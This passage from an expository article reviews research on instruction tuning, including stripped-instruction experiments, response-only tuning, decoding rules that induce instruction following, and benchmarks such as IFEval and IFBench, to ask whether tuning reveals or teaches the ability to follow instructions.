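In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed information from the instructions during tuning. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each task came with a written definition and worked examples.

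In one experiment, a model was trained with the definition of each classification task cut down to a list of permitted answers and with no definitions for other tasks. It did almost as well as a model trained on full definitions. In another experiment, the definitions stayed the same but the worked examples had wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training cases per task, and with 200 the correct examples gave only a slight advantage.

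Much of the gain from tuning came from learning which answers were allowed. The table shows results on classification tasks, and its last column divides the number of correct answers by the number in the right format.

| Model | Right format | Correct | Correct among those in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27% | 12.8% | 47% |
| T5 tuned on one case per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
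| Random choice of a permitted answer | 100% | 42.6% | 43% |

A small amount of tuning more than tripled the model's score, but its permitted answers were no more likely to be right than before. This comparison is imperfect because the untuned model may have used the right format mostly on easier tasks. After training on 200 cases per task, the model's score rose to 52%, so the longer training taught it more than the format.

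These results seem to contradict the FLAN experiment, in which removing the instructions made performance much worse. The worked examples probably explain much of the difference. In the experiment with stripped definitions, Kung and Peng left two examples in each prompt during training and testing, so the model could work out the task from them. The FLAN models had no examples, and the one trained on bare inputs and outputs also had to follow written instructions for the first time during the test.

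Models tuned on more varied requests may also depend more on definitions. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, without training it on their tasks. Removing the definitions lowered its classification score only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but on writing tasks, its overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A short list of labels is often enough to identify a classification task, whereas a request for a piece of writing can be interpreted in many ways.

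### Training on responses alone

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how little tuning a model needs. Tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses was enough to get a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to plan trips and speculate about alternate history. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn almost all their knowledge before tuning.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B and another base model, OLMo-7B, on about 1,000 responses from the same collection with the instructions left blank, so nothing in the training connected a request with its answer. They then had another language model compare each model's responses with those of a version tuned on both instructions and responses, and choose the better ones, with a correction for length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

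| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained only on responses followed instructions almost as well as models trained on instructions paired with responses. Some responses begin by repeating the request, which could have indirectly taught the models how requests relate to responses, but removing these openings barely changed OLMo's result.

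More surprisingly, most of the models trained on a single task could also answer unrelated questions. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained only on poems explained that the names generally came from geographical features and early settlers. The one trained on maths problems answered ordinary questions in prose, but often ended with the hash signs and number that mark the final answer in its training data. The only failure was the model trained on chess, which wrote chess games in response to almost everything, perhaps because nearly all games begin with one of very few moves.

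### Three rules and no training

Hewitt and colleagues also got Llama-2-7B to follow instructions without changing its parameters. They wrote three rules that adjust the score of each possible next token. One makes the end of the response more likely as it gets longer, one raises or lowers 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and one penalises tokens that the response already contains. If the rules give token *w* a total score of *r(w)*, its new probability is

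$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P_{\text{base}}(w) \times e^{r(w)}$$

A score of −2, for example, multiplies a token's probability by about 0.14 before rescaling. The 15 tokens include the angle bracket that starts a formatting tag, and "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin an unnecessary refusal.

With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the normally tuned version. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and 16.3% without the fixed adjustments.

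Two of the three rules deal with stopping and repetition. Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding, which often makes base models repeat themselves. The base model's 2.4% therefore probably understates how often it began a sensible answer, because a user will still prefer the other model if a good first paragraph is followed by the same sentence over and over.

The rules do not depend on the instruction. They are the same for a recipe request as for a biography request, so any differences between the two answers must come from the base model.

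Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether a model, given an instruction, assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a good response to some other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time as a base model and 77.4% after normal tuning. For "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", the base model might assign a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a poem about the sea, but an even higher one to another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake". Tuning then only needs to make such requests less likely.

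But a model can pass this test by matching topics, because a tiramisu recipe shares words with the request and a poem about the sea doesn't. The test doesn't show whether the model would distinguish a recipe with eggs from one without when the user has asked for no eggs.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that this kind of detail suffers. They also trained newer base models on responses alone. On average, people rated 84% of replies acceptable for Gemma models with 2 billion parameters and 90% for those with 9 billion. They then used the InFoBench test, which breaks each request into separate requirements.

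| Requirements met | Trained on pairs | Trained on responses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 74% |

One request was for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The model trained on instruction-response pairs did this. The model trained on responses alone also produced a list on the right subject with keywords in brackets, but it put the keywords before the questions and used commas instead of semicolons.

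### Revealed or taught?

These experiments could mean that a base model can already follow instructions and tuning only reveals this ability by making proper responses more likely, or that tuning teaches the model what instructions mean.

The experiments by Hewitt and colleagues are the best evidence for the first reading, because training on poems can't teach a model to explain the names of US states. FLAN and T0 improved with more kinds of task and more wordings, which supports the second reading, since extra variety shouldn't matter much if almost any tuning reveals the same ability. This support isn't decisive, because varied data may also be better at stopping a model from treating every request as one of its practice tasks.

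In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what tuning adds to a model from what the model already has. They changed only the model's last step, which turns its internal values into token probabilities, reasoning that anything learned this way must already be available inside the model. On reasoning tasks, this recovered only part of the improvement from full tuning, so they concluded that tuning isn't entirely superficial.

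Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, consider that test too narrow, because knowledge may be present in a form that the last step can't use. They instead ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

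$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here *P* is a program that adapts the model, and its length in bits includes any prompts, training examples or new parameters. A task is very simple for the model if a 200-word prompt is enough, and more complex if the program needs thousands of training examples.

One of their tasks was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows written rules that a computer can check, such as limits on length or the use of capital letters. They applied the same methods to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model before training, after its original training and after tuning.

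- Starting from random parameters, the best score they could reach was 26.6%, presumably because even nonsense can satisfy some of the rules.
- Starting from the base model, they could reach 68.5%, but this took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes.
- Starting from the tuned model, adding more than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made little difference to the score.

Tuning therefore made it easy to reach a level of performance that the original training had already made possible. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see this as support for the first reading. Three megabytes is tiny beside the terabytes of text in the original training, but it is about the size of *War and Peace* in plain text, so tuning could still have taught the model a lot.

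The numbers are upper limits, since a shorter program might exist. The tuned model had also been trained on data for IFEval, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Copying, fourth words and bans

The two readings make different predictions about the tasks that early models failed.

On the first reading, **copying** should be easy to fix. GPT-2 copied its input all the time without being asked, so tuning would only have to get it to do so on request. This doesn't explain why some tuned models corrected typos more often than untuned ones. The second reading explains it more easily, since well-spelled training responses would teach a model to write clean text. It also predicts that training on examples of faithfully copied mistakes would fix the problem. None of the experiments on stripped instructions or response tuning tested this prediction.

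**Naming the fourth word** of a sentence is different, because GPT-2 showed hardly any sign of this ability under any decoding method. If tuning only reveals abilities, it should help little here, and the models of 2022 and 2023 did keep failing at rules about counting and position. But the second reading predicts the same failure, since T0's organisers removed such prompts and few customers would have asked InstructGPT to do this. Neither reading fully explains why reasoning models later succeeded at this kind of rule. A model that numbers the words in its working turns one hard step into several easy ones, and it may have learned to do this long after the tuning that taught it to answer requests.

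Explicit bans on words are the best way to distinguish between the readings, because the model has to avoid a word that becomes more likely once the text mentions it. Models can't learn this from training on responses alone, because that training never shows them the ban. The three rules can't produce it either, because they are the same for every request. If models adapted in these ways obey bans as well as normally tuned models do, they must have learned to do so from ordinary text.

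The InFoBench results come closest to testing this, though they cover requirements of every kind. Models trained only on responses met 69% and 74% of the requirements, so their original training had already taught them most of what they needed. Training on pairs of instructions and responses added 5 to 8 percentage points. The tuned GPT-3 ignored "don't" instructions until researchers reworded them, which suggests that earlier models, at least, had trouble with bans even after training on pairs.

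A better experiment would train some models on instruction-response pairs and others on responses alone, then test both on the Turking Test's word task, copying sentences that contain typos, and following a list of things to avoid. The first reading predicts small gaps between the two groups on every task, while the second predicts large gaps wherever the request goes against a common pattern in text.

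### Recent base models are not like GPT-3

Most of the evidence for the first reading comes from base models released in 2023 or later, which may have been trained on far more instruction data than GPT-3 was. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers now commonly include such data in the original training. If a base model was already trained on millions of requests with answers, it is not surprising that a thousand more examples, or a few poems, are enough to make it answer.

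They tested OLMo-7B because its developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. It behaved much like Llama-2-7B, whose training data is secret. This is good evidence that deliberate instruction data isn't necessary. OLMo-7B may still have learned from examples included by accident, though, because the web is full of questions with answers. An and colleagues mention Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that developers often use as training text.

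Original training and tuning have since become harder to tell apart. According to the position paper *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025), the original training text now includes textbooks, code and artificially generated data as well as web pages. Some developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns from a smaller, more specialised set of texts. People still call the result a base model if it hasn't been tuned.

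Some researchers now add instructions to this text on purpose. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) mixed ordinary documents with computer-generated requests and responses based on them. *FineInstructions* (2026) used about 18 million instruction templates to turn documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. An article about volcanoes, for example, might become a question about why volcanoes erupt, with an answer drawn from the article.

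A model trained on such data would be a poor stand-in for GPT-3. If it answered "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" without any tuning, this would show only that its developers had taught it to follow instructions at an earlier stage of training. Experiments to explain the models of 2020 need base models trained on text from that time, or at least on a dataset whose contents are public.

### Practising exact rules

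Developers now also train models directly on precise constraints. The IFEval benchmark has 541 prompts, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) counts 25 types of rule among them. A program can check each rule, so it can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning without a human rater. If the instruction asks for exactly three bullet points, the model earns a point for writing three and nothing for writing four.

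Practice at obeying exact rules helps models with familiar rules but carries over poorly to new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the IFBench test with 58 new types of rule, found that most models had become too closely fitted to a small set of rules. This supports the view that models have to learn many of these rules separately, since a general ability revealed by practice should have helped with new rules too. However, models may do worse on IFBench partly because its rules are harder.

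IFBench's prompts contain at most two rules each, and every rule applies to the whole response. Real requests often have rules for only part of a response. A user might want no commas in the second paragraph but ordinary punctuation elsewhere. A model can obey a general ban on commas by making them less likely throughout, but this request also requires it to keep track of where it is in its own text. *LIFT* (2026) provides a test and training data with rules that cover only part of a response, and with requirements about content as well as form.
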